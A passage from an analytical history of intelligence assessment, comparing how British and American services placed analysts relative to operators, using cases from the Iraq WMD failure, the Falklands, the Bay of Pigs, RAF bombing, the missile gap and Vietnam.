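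Each step seemed reasonable when SIS took it. The government was short of money in the 1970s, and in the 1990s SIS lost a quarter of its staff and spending and 40% of its senior officers. Computers let everyone see a report at once, so a separate office to distribute reports seemed less necessary. The same retired officer acknowledged that sitting together also helped requirements officers get to know the agents better, which helped them judge the reports and made them more alert to fabrication. Davies admits that he too overlooked what the last change would do to quality control.

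### What SIS's agents knew about Iraq

Until December 1998, most of what Britain knew about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons came from United Nations inspectors. After they left, Britain relied heavily on a few agents. In September 2002 the government published a dossier stating that Iraq had such weapons and was producing more, but after the invasion of March 2003 investigators found no significant stocks. A Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, then compared the official assessments with the reports behind them. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, also drew on SIS's post-war checks of its sources.

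| Source | What he reported before the war | Judgement after the war |
|---|---|---|
| First dominant SIS source | Some subjects with authority, but on chemical and biological stocks only what others in his circle told him | Accurate on some key issues |
| Second dominant SIS source | Chemical and biological programmes, quoting a new sub-source | Serious doubts about the sub-source |
| New SIS source "on trial" | Production of chemical and biological agents | SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003 |
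| Two further SIS sources | A less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons | Still reliable |
| Refugee reporting through a foreign service | Mobile plants for making biological agents | Reports seriously flawed |

The two dominant sources supplied about two-thirds of the reports in circulation in 2002. London had also received contrary data from the two SIS sources whose reliability nobody later questioned, and their reports were the least alarming. SIS had warned readers that the second dominant source's informant had links to opposition groups and might embellish. The problem was how much weight officials gave to each report.

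The Committee of Privy Counsellors gave three reasons for the number of bad reports. Information passed through long chains of informants, SIS asked dependable agents about matters well beyond what they usually reported on, and officials who were short of sources trusted untried ones more readily. A Requirements officer with enough authority could have objected to each of these practices. Two witnesses told the committee that this had not happened because, since the reorganisation of the 1990s, the officer who checked a source had worked for a team leader under pressure to produce results. Another reason they gave was that SIS had moved experienced staff into running agents and left more of the checking to junior officers.

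Sir Richard Dearlove, the chief of SIS, defended the arrangement, saying it was meant to make the people who ran operations answer for the accuracy of their reports as well as for obtaining them. He also described a tougher procedure for evaluating sources, which SIS had introduced between 1999 and 2001. He conceded that officers had not fully applied it in one Iraqi case, but pointed out that it had worked in others. He thought the main problem was a shortage of experienced people. The officers best able to judge an agent are usually those who can recruit one, so moving one to a checking desk leaves a gap in operations. Any service that separates the two functions will have such gaps, and they will affect a small service most.

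### The report that the experts did not see

On 11 September 2002 SIS issued a report from the new source on trial, who claimed that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. SIS hoped he would become a major asset, so it showed the report to very few people. SIS's own technical experts provisionally supported issuing it. The next day Dearlove described the source to the prime minister, Tony Blair, and told him the source was still unproven.

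Britain's leading government specialists on chemical weapons worked elsewhere, in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. Brian Jones, who headed the relevant branch, returned from leave on 18 September, six days before the government published the dossier. His staff told him that some of its judgements went further than the intelligence supported, and he put his concerns in writing the following day. His managers replied that the new report, which he was not allowed to see, justified the firmer language.

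The Committee of Privy Counsellors agreed that SIS had good reason to protect the source, but found that a few experts could still have been allowed to read his report. Withholding it had led to a stronger statement in the dossier than the evidence supported, and had denied SIS the advice of experts who could have helped it judge the source. The Joint Intelligence Committee had no reason to know that the experts had not seen the report.

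Jones and his staff did not depend on SIS for pay or promotion, but SIS decided what they could read, which put them in much the same position as the imaginary civilian office that relied on the army's summaries. Jones wrote that Iraq had "probably" gone on producing chemical agents after 1998, but objected to the claim that intelligence "shows" this. If he had read and discredited the report, the dossier would probably have been more tentative, but it would still have described Iraq as likely to have the weapons.

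### Two explanations of the same weakness

The Committee of Privy Counsellors traced the weak checking to the budget cuts and reorganisation of the mid-1990s. Davies argues that the decline began in 1974, and that by 1994 SIS had sacrificed checking to operations at least three times. When ministers demanded more intelligence in 2001 and 2002, the system had no spare capacity. If the cuts caused the weakness, more money and experienced staff might be enough to fix it. If Davies is right, Requirements also needs a place on the board, because SIS will put operations ahead of a junior office again the next time money is short.

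Davies's own history partly supports the committee, though. He writes that Requirements kept working reasonably effectively until the cuts that followed the Cold War. By then the checkers had sat beside Production officers and shared a director with them for more than a decade, which counts against the idea that co-location itself did the damage. The 1990s reorganisation put the checkers under the controllers at about the time they became fewer and less experienced, so it is unclear which change mattered more. A director of Requirements with a seat on the board would probably have fought the final step harder than a deputy could.

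The committee had also studied British intelligence on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan, and regarded all four cases as successes to some degree. The same service had collected much of that intelligence, so weak checking did not always lead to failure. But Davies points out that the committee published no list of good and bad sources for those countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mix of sources on Iraq was unusually poor.

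Aldrich (2005), in *Whitehall and the Iraq War*, notes that most Western services believed Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons capability, which makes it harder to blame SIS's structure. Germany's foreign intelligence service agreed even though its government opposed the war, so a wish to please ministers is a poor explanation there. However, the services exchanged reports, so their judgements were not independent.

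Aldrich also suggests how an honest preconception could have taken hold. Specialists in this field often stay in it for their whole careers, and the people who overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002 had underestimated them in 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. The Committee of Privy Counsellors similarly noticed that past underestimates influenced later assessments more than past overestimates did. On plague, for example, the Joint Intelligence Committee moved between saying that Iraq "possibly" and "probably" held the agent, although it had received little further intelligence, most of it old or unconvincing. Better-placed checkers could have marked hearsay as hearsay, but the people receiving their reports would still have expected the worst.

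### The repair of 2005

In January 2005 the press learned that SIS had brought back the post of deputy director for Requirements. Davies regards this as a return to the diminished position Requirements held in 1993. The deputy worked under the director who also ran Production, and the regional controllers still represented SIS when officials drafted national assessments. Davies thinks reform will be incomplete until Requirements has its own place on the board.

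The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the government's account of its reforms, describes a full-time senior officer in SIS who oversees the quality of reports and the evaluation of sources. SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff also agreed on a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary. This procedure would have helped Jones, provided somebody with access to the report had realised he needed it.

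The Committee of Privy Counsellors had found the Assessments Staff skilful but small, and staffed mostly by officials on short loans from other departments. The government had planned to include permanent members when it created the staff in 1968, but could not offer them enough chances of promotion. In 2005 ministers decided to enlarge the staff by about a third and to create a team to review and challenge its work. They also established a head of the analytical profession to advise on recruitment, training and careers. The challenge team works for the organisation it criticises, as Israel's review department does, but the Assessments Staff does not run agents or command troops.

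Jones's branch stayed in the Ministry of Defence. The committee had considered moving the Defence Intelligence Staff out of the ministry but decided against it, because the ministry needed the staff for everything from buying equipment to conducting operations. The government instead included the staff in the process that sets national intelligence priorities and gave its civilian employees a confidential way to dissent.

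### The Falklands and a more independent chair

Twenty years earlier Britain had moved assessment further from a policy department. On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it claimed. At the time, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee came from the Foreign Office, which had been trying to keep negotiations with Argentina going. Ministers asked a committee under Lord Franks to examine how the government had handled the dispute.

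The Joint Intelligence Committee had last fully assessed the Argentine threat to the Falklands in July 1981. Over the next eight months its Latin American group met 18 times without discussing the islands. Officials considered at least four times whether to update the assessment, but did not start until March 1982. They then held back the new paper for a ministerial meeting that never took place. On 31 March, two days before the invasion, a hurried assessment concluded that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force.

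Lord Franks and his colleagues thought the assessment system had been too passive. They suspected that officials had given too much weight to reassuring secret reports and too little to Argentina's diplomatic moves and newspaper campaign. They recommended a review of the system and suggested that the government consider a full-time chairman. *The Falkland Islands* (1983), a briefing note from the governing party's research department, explains that the chairman would come from the Cabinet Office rather than the Foreign Office. According to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates, Margaret Thatcher said in May 1984 that the government had carried out both recommendations.

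Besides moving the chairman to make the role more independent, the Franks committee wanted the Assessments Staff to work more closely with the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, so that diplomatic news would reach the people judging the threat. It did not claim that these changes would have produced a warning in 1982, and it called any view of what they might have achieved speculative. The committee thought that Argentina's rulers had decided to invade at a very late stage and that Britain could not have foreseen the attack.

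The chair's independence later weakened. The Committee of Privy Counsellors recorded that the prime minister's foreign affairs adviser and the head of the Cabinet Office's defence and overseas secretariat had each chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee at various times. So in some years after the chair moved out of the Foreign Office, it was held by someone who advised the prime minister on policy. By 2004 it was a separate post again, but its holder ranked below the agency heads and two other members. The Privy Counsellors wanted a chair who had dealt with ministers at a very senior level and was probably in their last job, and so would not be seeking another promotion. The government agreed to use these criteria.

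### What distance cost in Britain

Some of the best evidence for having assessors and operators work closely together comes from the Iraqi case. The Assessments Staff were outside SIS and had no agents of their own to defend, but the Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the Staff did not fully know the backgrounds of key informants or what those informants could have seen for themselves. The Staff therefore could not allow properly for an informant's motives, and much of that task fell to the agencies, which might favour their own sources. Moving the Staff still further from the agencies would have made this worse.

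The refugee who described mobile plants for making biological agents is another example. A foreign service handled him, and SIS could not question him directly until well after the war. It then learned that the plants would have produced a wet slurry, a detail missing from the earlier reports. Slurry does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Assessors in London could not have supplied this detail themselves, however independent they were. The committee concluded that if SIS had been able to speak to him from 2000, the main evidence that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent would not have existed.

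Distance between assessment and operations also delays warnings. If a railway clerk reports that flatcars will leave tonight, a separate office that reads his report days later cannot warn anyone in time. In 2003 Britain set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, where analysts from several agencies work together on terrorist threats. The Committee of Privy Counsellors judged it a success after a year, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office reported that other countries had copied it. The committee also credited the successes against Libya and the Khan network to teams of collectors and analysts who shared all the available intelligence.

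Yet it advised against a similar centre for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Terrorism requires day-to-day decisions, whereas weapons programmes develop over years, so it preferred to leave weapons experts in their own organisations and connect them through a network. The distinction is sensible. An analyst helping to stop an attack this week needs to sit near the people running the agents, but one judging whether a country could build a weapon in five years can work further away and may think more clearly there.

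### The Bay of Pigs: analysts outside the secret

The CIA has long employed both operators and analysts, but in 1961 it kept them well apart. Its Directorate of Plans ran covert operations, while a separate directorate analysed intelligence. In April of that year about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the Directorate of Plans, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days.

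Richard Bissell, who directed the operation, had not asked the agency's analysts to examine the plan, though two of them knew a good deal about landings. Robert Amory, the head of analysis, had commanded an amphibious regiment in the Pacific during the Second World War. Sherman Kent, by then in charge of the national estimates, had overseen much of the intelligence work for the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942. Secrecy was the obvious reason for leaving them out, although newspapers had already described the exiles' training camps.

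In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the CIA's inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), examined the project's planning, command and intelligence support. He objected that the officers who interpreted the intelligence for the invasion were also deeply involved in preparing it, and so were no longer in a good position to judge the intelligence objectively. Kirkpatrick was not a detached observer, since he began his inquiry while the CIA and the military were blaming each other, but other testimony supports him on this point.

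Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, testified that he had relied on the Defense Department to judge the military side of the plan. "I didn't look to our people for military judgments," he said, as quoted in War on the Rocks. But the chiefs of the armed forces disclaimed responsibility and regarded the invasion as the CIA's operation from start to finish. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, said he had misgivings from the beginning. Nobody outside the project had clear responsibility for judging whether it would work.

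In December 1960 the American agencies estimated that the organised opposition was too weak to pose a serious threat to Castro, and in March 1961 Kent advised Dulles that Castro's position was likely to grow stronger. But Kent could not explain what this meant for a landing he was not supposed to know about. His paper could even have encouraged the planners to attack soon, before Castro grew stronger. To be useful, the analysts needed to tell Dulles how the landing force of 1,400 men was likely to fare, the kind of conditional prediction Kendall had wanted in 1949.

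The case is therefore evidence against letting operators judge their own plan without an outside check, and against keeping analysts too separate to provide one. If Amory's staff had received the plan while still answering to Amory, they could have compared it with their own estimates of Castro's army and popular support. President Kennedy might still have gone ahead, but he would have heard an assessment from people who had not spent a year preparing the invasion.

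### The Counterterrorist Center

In 1986, after a series of hijackings and airport attacks, the CIA's director, William Casey, tried the opposite approach by creating a Counterterrorist Center where operations officers, analysts and technical specialists worked together. An analyst who noticed a gap in the reporting could ask a case officer to put a question to an agent, and the officer could ask the analyst whether an agent's story matched other evidence. The same exchange between separate directorates might have taken much longer and involved more supervisors.

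The national commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the centre's analysts had concentrated on immediate threats and support for operations, leaving too little time for longer studies of al-Qaeda. This differs from the problem that critics of placing analysts close to operations usually fear. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, had recognised the problem by late 2000. In July 2001 the centre set up a branch for strategic assessment, but it struggled to find about ten analysts to staff it, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

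Kent had predicted this drift towards small urgent questions in 1949, and it could happen without anyone censoring an analyst or rejecting a warning. CIA analysts did tell President George W. Bush in August 2001 that Osama bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States. A stronger strategic branch might have given Bush a fuller picture of al-Qaeda, but it could not have supplied the date or the targets without better information from agents and other agencies.

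### The mission centres of 2015

In 2015 another director, John Brennan, extended the idea to most of the CIA's work. He created ten mission centres, six for regions and four for subjects such as terrorism and weapons. An assistant director ran each centre, whose staff included both operations officers and analysts. The old directorates survived but now concentrated on hiring, training and professional standards.

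This arrangement split control over analysts' work. The head of a centre, who might be an operations officer, set their daily tasks, while the directorate of analysis remained their professional home. Having that home outside the operational chain gives analysts some protection, but less if the head of the centre also has a large say in their appraisals. The risk to their independence is greatest when a centre runs a covert programme against a country and its analysts have to judge whether that programme is working.

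Later directors kept the model but changed the list of centres. Mike Pompeo added centres for Korea and Iran in 2017. In 2021 William Burns returned that work to the regional centres and created one centre for China and another for technology and other global problems. These changes show which subjects the directors considered urgent, but little about the quality of the analysis. The CIA has not published figures that would let outsiders compare its forecasts before and after 2015, or see whether analysts in the centres disagreed less often with their operational colleagues.

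### Comparing before with after

Other conditions changed along with the services' structure. SIS put its checkers under the controllers while it was losing a quarter of its staff. Its main target shifted from the Soviet Union to weapons programmes and terrorism, and in 2002 it was trying to expand its coverage of Iraq quickly. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center received far more people and money after September 2001, so any later improvement may owe more to its size than to where its staff sat.

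Major surprises are also rare, and governments usually reorganise after one. Suppose a service suffers a serious warning failure once every fifteen years on average, with the failures falling at random. It has about a 51% chance of going ten years without one, even if nothing changes. A reform that halves the failure rate raises that chance to about 72%. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.4 times as likely after such a reform as after one that has no effect, so they are very weak evidence that a new structure works.

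A service could learn more from its smaller judgements, which are far more numerous. Davies suggests comparing the proportion of strong and weak sources in Iraq with the proportion in earlier operations against the Soviet Union and China. SIS could go further and use its old files to compare the grades Requirements officers gave agents with what it later learned about those agents, for the years before and after each reorganisation. This would show whether the officers caught fewer bad sources once they sat beside Production, or only once they worked for it.

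## Cases in which separate staffs read the same evidence

A better way to test separation is to compare the judgments of two offices with different employers that saw much the same evidence, in cases where it later became clear which was closer to the truth. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) pointed out that studying only failures cannot test an explanation for them, because the supposed cause may have been just as common among successes. He thought comparisons within a single case could still make an explanation more plausible.

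In the river example, suppose that an army staff and a civilian office both read the clerk's report about the flatcars, and only the army staff explained it away. The report was the same, so the difference must come from the readers. The army may have wanted to protect its northern fortifications, or it may have known more about exercises. It therefore helps to ask whether the mistake suited the parent organisation, whether the separate staff saw the original evidence, and whether the disagreement changed any decision.

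### Bomber Command and its photographs

In 1941 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Germany mostly at night because it had lost too many aircraft in daylight raids. Crews navigated largely by calculating their position from speed, heading and time. When they returned, they told intelligence officers where they had dropped their bombs. These early accounts were encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

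The RAF planned on the same optimistic basis. In January 1941 it proposed to destroy Germany's synthetic oil plants, assuming that half the aircraft it sent would find their targets. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, had estimated only three months earlier that between one in five and one in three did. On 28 December 1940 the RAF's own photographic interpreters had also circulated a report that found no major damage to two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, although crews had reported nearly 300 attacks on them. The report went to Peirse and to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF. Portal submitted his paper on the oil plan the next day, and about two weeks later he assured Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that it rested on actual experience of night operations.

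Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, then had the claims checked by someone outside the RAF. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, compared 633 photographs from night raids in June and July 1941 with what the crews had reported. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target.

| Aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target | Share that came within five miles |
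|---|---|
| All targets | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | One in ten |
| Nights with a full moon | Two in five |
| Nights without a moon | One in fifteen |

A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews counted as successful had probably bombed open country. About a third of the aircraft that set out did not claim to have attacked. If one in three of the rest came within five miles of the target, the success rate for the whole force was about 22%.

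Bomber Command's officers objected to the report. Peirse did not believe that such poor bombing could have caused the damage he thought the RAF had done. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, argued that the weather had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. But Sir Arthur Harris, who later took over the command, said that the cameras went to the best crews. Butt acknowledged that nearly half the photographs were taken at some point in the flight other than the moment of bombing.

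These objections were reasonable, but later research supported Butt. The Royal Air Force's history of its operational research describes a study of navigators' logs from 178 flights in 1941. On 61% of those flights, the navigator never managed to fix the aircraft's position.

The mistake suited Bomber Command, which needed to show that bombing worked. But nobody had to lie, because crews flying at night often sincerely believed they had found the target. Butt had the two things a separate assessor most needs, the original photographs and a reader the RAF could not ignore. Churchill told Portal that the paper was very serious and asked for proposals. Portal doubted the exact figures but agreed that the RAF had to improve its navigation.

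In September 1941 the Air Staff, the RAF's planners in London, drew up a plan to destroy 43 German towns with a total population of 15 million. They now assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would reach their targets, and calculated that they would need 4,000 heavy bombers. They accepted the evidence that bombing was inaccurate, and used it to argue for a much larger force aimed at targets that were harder to miss. Portal told Churchill that this force could break Germany in six months. Churchill was sceptical, and replied that perfect accuracy would make the existing force four times as effective, but he did not abandon the bombing campaign.

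Cherwell was not neutral about bombing either. In March 1942 he wrote a paper in favour of destroying German workers' houses. Patrick Blackett, the Navy's chief scientist, thought the paper's estimate of the likely damage was at least six times too high, though his own service wanted long-range aircraft for the war against submarines. Being outside the RAF had helped Cherwell question its crews' claims, but it did not make him better at predicting what bombing would achieve.

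What happened next also counts against the view that assessors must work outside the organisation they assess. Peirse asked for a research section of his own in August 1941, and it opened in September. It belonged to Bomber Command, but its head had direct access to the commander at any time and could see all the information about past raids. When the command introduced a radio navigation aid called Gee in March 1942, the section measured only moderate gains in bombing efficiency, from 33% to 44% against coastal towns in Germany and from 23% to 29% against inland towns outside the Ruhr. These results suggest that the section did not simply tell its chief what he wanted to hear. But measuring Gee's effect was easier than judging whether bombing could win the war, and the command wanted to know how well Gee worked.

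### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States, and within weeks the same type of rocket put the first satellite into orbit. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts that many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was building a dangerous lead. This supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the close 1960 presidential election.

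The American agencies did not disagree much at first. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, recalled in an interview that they had started with arbitrary round numbers and asked how soon the Soviet Union could reach them (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz*, 1986). In August 1958 they judged that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the dispute over the size and pace of the Soviet ICBM programme to late 1959, when estimators began to forecast how many launchers the Soviets would actually deploy.

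By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast, so they printed three possible programmes. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Navy preferred the smallest. The Air Force favoured the largest and the CIA the one in between. The same organisations still disagreed in June 1961, when they contributed to a new estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

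| Organisation | Forecast made in August 1960 for mid-1961 | Launchers thought to be ready in June 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 |
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | A few |

The Soviet Union had four operational launchers at Plesetsk, north of Moscow, and some at its test site. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, it never placed more than these four at Plesetsk for its first type of ICBM, which was too impractical to deploy in numbers.

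The order of the estimates is consistent with the idea that each service's interests shaped its figures. The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of both. The Army and the Navy competed with it for money and had reason to doubt its figures. But the Navy was also building missile submarines, which were easier to justify if Soviet missiles could destroy American bases on land. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate was less accurate than those of the Army and the Navy, which both had a stake in the outcome.

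Interest also explains only part of the error. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was four times as high as the Army and Navy's, but even the lower forecast was about twelve times the number at Plesetsk. All the agencies assumed that a country with a working ICBM would build many of them quickly. The CIA's draft talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the scare without causing it. It blamed the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on estimators, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but the size of the error the agencies shared supports this part of its argument.

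All the agencies had access to much of the same evidence. In February 1960 a small group with members from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency began to look for Soviet missile bases. Two months later it concluded that the test site at Tyuratam was the only operational base. The existing national estimate had projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year. The group could not rule out other bases, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Analysts could therefore take the lack of sightings as evidence of a small force or suppose that more missiles were in unphotographed areas, depending on what they already expected.

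British and American analysts saw very similar raw intelligence, but the British made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. They had started from different assumptions, which worked better for ICBMs than for the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe, where their estimates were rather poor. Their distance from the American defence budget is therefore probably not why they did better on ICBMs.

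The Army and Navy's dissent did not end the scare. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful satellite mission in August 1960 reduced the uncertainty, but only a mission in late 1961 proved that no large missile force was hidden in Siberia. In September 1961 the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and kept to about 50. President John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, still went ahead with a large missile programme, so the correction affected policy less than one might expect.

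### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The 1967 dispute over communist strength in South Vietnam is the clearest American example of a separate staff giving way. The CIA's total was about twice that of General William Westmoreland's command. They largely agreed about regular troops, and most of the difference came from guerrillas, political organisers and part-time village militias known as self-defence forces.

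Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, began to doubt the official count in 1966. A captured communist document listed just over 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province, where the military's own records showed about 4,500. Adams looked at other captured papers and concluded that the national count was far too low. He worked from translations of these papers, so he did not have to rely on the command's summary, although the military ran the centre in Saigon that translated most of them.

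Westmoreland had reason to prefer a low figure because a much larger enemy would make success in his war of attrition look distant. In August 1967 his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, sent a cable opposing the inclusion of the self-defence forces. Including them would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, but the command had been telling reporters it was about 299,000. Abrams feared that the press would draw an "erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

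The command also had a serious military reason for leaving out the self-defence forces, which included old people, women and teenagers, who had few weapons and rarely left their villages. Counting them with trained battalions could misrepresent the enemy's fighting power. The CIA's analysts replied that these people laid mines and set booby traps, which caused a substantial share of American casualties. They thought that a commander planning to wear down the enemy had to count them.

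The agencies were trying to write a joint estimate, and neither side would accept the other's total. In September Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, sent a team to Saigon under George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam. Westmoreland's officers held to a total of about 300,000. After several days of argument, Carver met Westmoreland, and they agreed that the estimate would leave the self-defence forces out of the total and list political organisers separately from soldiers. Carver cabled Helms that they had resolved the impasse.

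The final version, in November 1967, gave an enemy military force of 223,000 to 248,000. It put the number of political organisers at 75,000 to 85,000 and described the self-defence forces without giving a current figure. The two ranges add up to 298,000 to 333,000, so the lowest total was within about a thousand of the figure the command had been giving to the press. A careful reader could still learn that the militias existed, but anyone who compared the new military figure with the old total of 299,000 might think the enemy had shrunk, when much of the difference came from the new categories.

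Adams later recalled that Sherman Kent, who still headed the board that supervised national estimates, asked him whether they had gone beyond the bounds of "reasonable dishonesty". The story comes only from Adams, who was by then campaigning against the compromise. If the story is accurate, Kent, who had argued in 1949 for protecting estimators from operational chiefs, doubted the figures but let them through.

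The CIA answered to neither Westmoreland nor the Defense Department, and it had seen the captured documents. It gave way because the estimate was supposed to represent the whole government, and a public quarrel with the army during a war would have been very damaging. Because the CIA was separate from the military, Helms had the authority to print its own number with the military's objection beside it, but he chose not to.

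Some of the pressure for a higher count had come from inside the command. Its intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, prepared a cable in May 1967 that would have raised the number of irregulars. He later testified that Westmoreland held it back because it would be a political bombshell in Washington. Westmoreland denied suppressing intelligence and sued CBS for accusing him of it, but they settled in 1985 without a verdict. By McChristian's account, an intelligence officer had reached an unwelcome conclusion, and the operational commander he worked for was able to stop it.

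On 30 and 31 January 1968 communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. The attacks made the optimism of late 1967 look misplaced, and the CIA went back to arguing for a higher total. The attackers were mostly organised troops and guerrillas, so the offensive did not show how many villagers belonged to the militias or how much they mattered, though many people took it as proof that the CIA had been right. Nobody has produced a count as decisive as the satellite photographs of Soviet missile bases. The CIA was probably closer on the number of people working against the Americans, but how best to classify them is still open to argument.

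### The dissents on Iraq

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They had written it in about three weeks because Congress was preparing to vote on the use of force. Three organisations disagreed with important parts of it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of investigators, searched for the weapons and interviewed Iraqi officials.

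| Subject | Majority judgement | Dissent | Investigators' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Iraq had restarted it and would probably have a bomb within the decade | The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Aluminium tubes | Iraq probably wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium | The Energy Department's specialists thought this unlikely, and the State Department's bureau agreed | Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets |
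| Small drones | Iraq probably intended them to deliver biological agents | Air Force intelligence thought their main purpose was reconnaissance | Evidence pointed to reconnaissance |

Iraq had tried to buy as many as 60,000 of the tubes, which were made of a strong aluminium alloy and had an outside diameter of 81 millimetres. The CIA argued that their strength and fine tolerances suited centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, replied that the tubes were too narrow, too long and too thick-walled for any efficient design. Iraq had already used tubes of the same size for rockets.

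The dissents matched expertise more clearly than organisational distance. The Energy Department knew about centrifuges, and the Air Force flew its own drones. Neither had an obvious interest in making Iraq look harmless. The State Department's position is harder to interpret, because Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to work through the United Nations and may have welcomed doubts about the case for war. However, the department's intelligence bureau had also criticised weak evidence under other secretaries. The CIA was the leading supporter of the mistaken view of the tubes, even though it was independent of both the diplomats and the armed forces and had no weapons programme of its own to protect.

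Expertise did not always help either. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in weapons such as rockets, judged that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets, so the CIA could cite the apparent experts on rockets against the experts on centrifuges. The Energy Department rejected the main piece of evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, based on weaker signs such as Iraq's efforts to buy magnets and machine tools.

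The dissenters had seen the important technical evidence, and the estimate included their objections. But the objections had little effect on the decision to go to war. A public version, released on 4 October, did not name the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. Members of Congress could read the secret version, but few did before they voted on 10 and 11 October to authorise force. In early 2003, Powell's own analysts identified 38 weak or unsupported claims in a draft of his speech to the United Nations. His staff removed or changed 28 of them. Powell kept the argument about the tubes, though he told his audience that experts disagreed.

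The State Department's bureau could correct some details when it worked directly for the person giving the speech. A better-written dissent probably would not have prevented the war. Jervis doubts that any assessment faithful to the available information would have led to a different decision, since Iraq's secrecy and past deception made it hard to show that the country had nothing to hide.

### When the staffs agreed

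The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and put its stock of chemical agents at between 100 and 500 tonnes. The State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, which dissented on other points, did not dissent from the main conclusion about these weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no militarily significant stocks and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

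This is the strongest evidence in the American record against relying on separate staffs. The same small bureau that had resisted the majority on nuclear weapons accepted a judgement that was just as wrong. Its analysts answered to the same chief and could have written another dissent. But they shared the belief that Iraq had kept weapons after 1991, so they were like the independent staff in the river example, which read every report but started from the wrong probability. The belief was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had lied to inspectors and had not accounted for all its old stocks.

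The agencies also relied on some of the same poor sources. Much of the case for mobile biological plants came from the refugee whose reports the Butler Review later found seriously flawed. A foreign service controlled access to him, so another American office reading the same reports would have added very little independent evidence.

Jervis rejects the common explanation that political pressure caused the mistaken estimates. He argues that the analysts made errors, but that better work would mostly have made them less certain. This seems right for chemical and biological weapons. A careful analyst in 2002 could have said that Iraq probably had some weapons and that the recent evidence was thin. This would still have been wrong about what Iraq had, but Congress would have learned how much of the judgement depended on Iraq's past behaviour.

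Agreement of this kind leaves less of a record than disagreement. Historians remember Butt, Adams and the Energy Department's centrifuge experts because they disagreed with somebody more powerful and had good evidence. Offices that agreed with the majority, or dissented and were wrong, attract less attention. The Air Force's dissent of September 1961, for example, was even further from the truth than the estimate it opposed.

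Suppose two staffs answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions, and each gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the second staff will be right on about 16 of the 20 questions the first gets wrong, and a decision-maker who hears from both will be warned of those errors. But if a shared belief leads both staffs to make the same 15 mistakes, and their other five differ, the second staff will be right on only five of the 20. In both cases, one staff is right whenever the two disagree, so a historian who studies only the famous disputes cannot tell how often a second staff would have helped.

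### How the WMD Commission defended separate units

After the failure on Iraq, an American presidential commission known as the WMD Commission considered how to organise the analysts. By 2005 most of the 15 organisations in the American intelligence community had at least one analytic unit. In *Analysis*, a chapter of its report, the commission called the separation of these units vital because it encouraged competition, preserved different viewpoints and let analysts develop different specialities. The dispute over the tubes supports the point about specialities, since a single central staff might not have employed centrifuge engineers who could contradict its main analysts.

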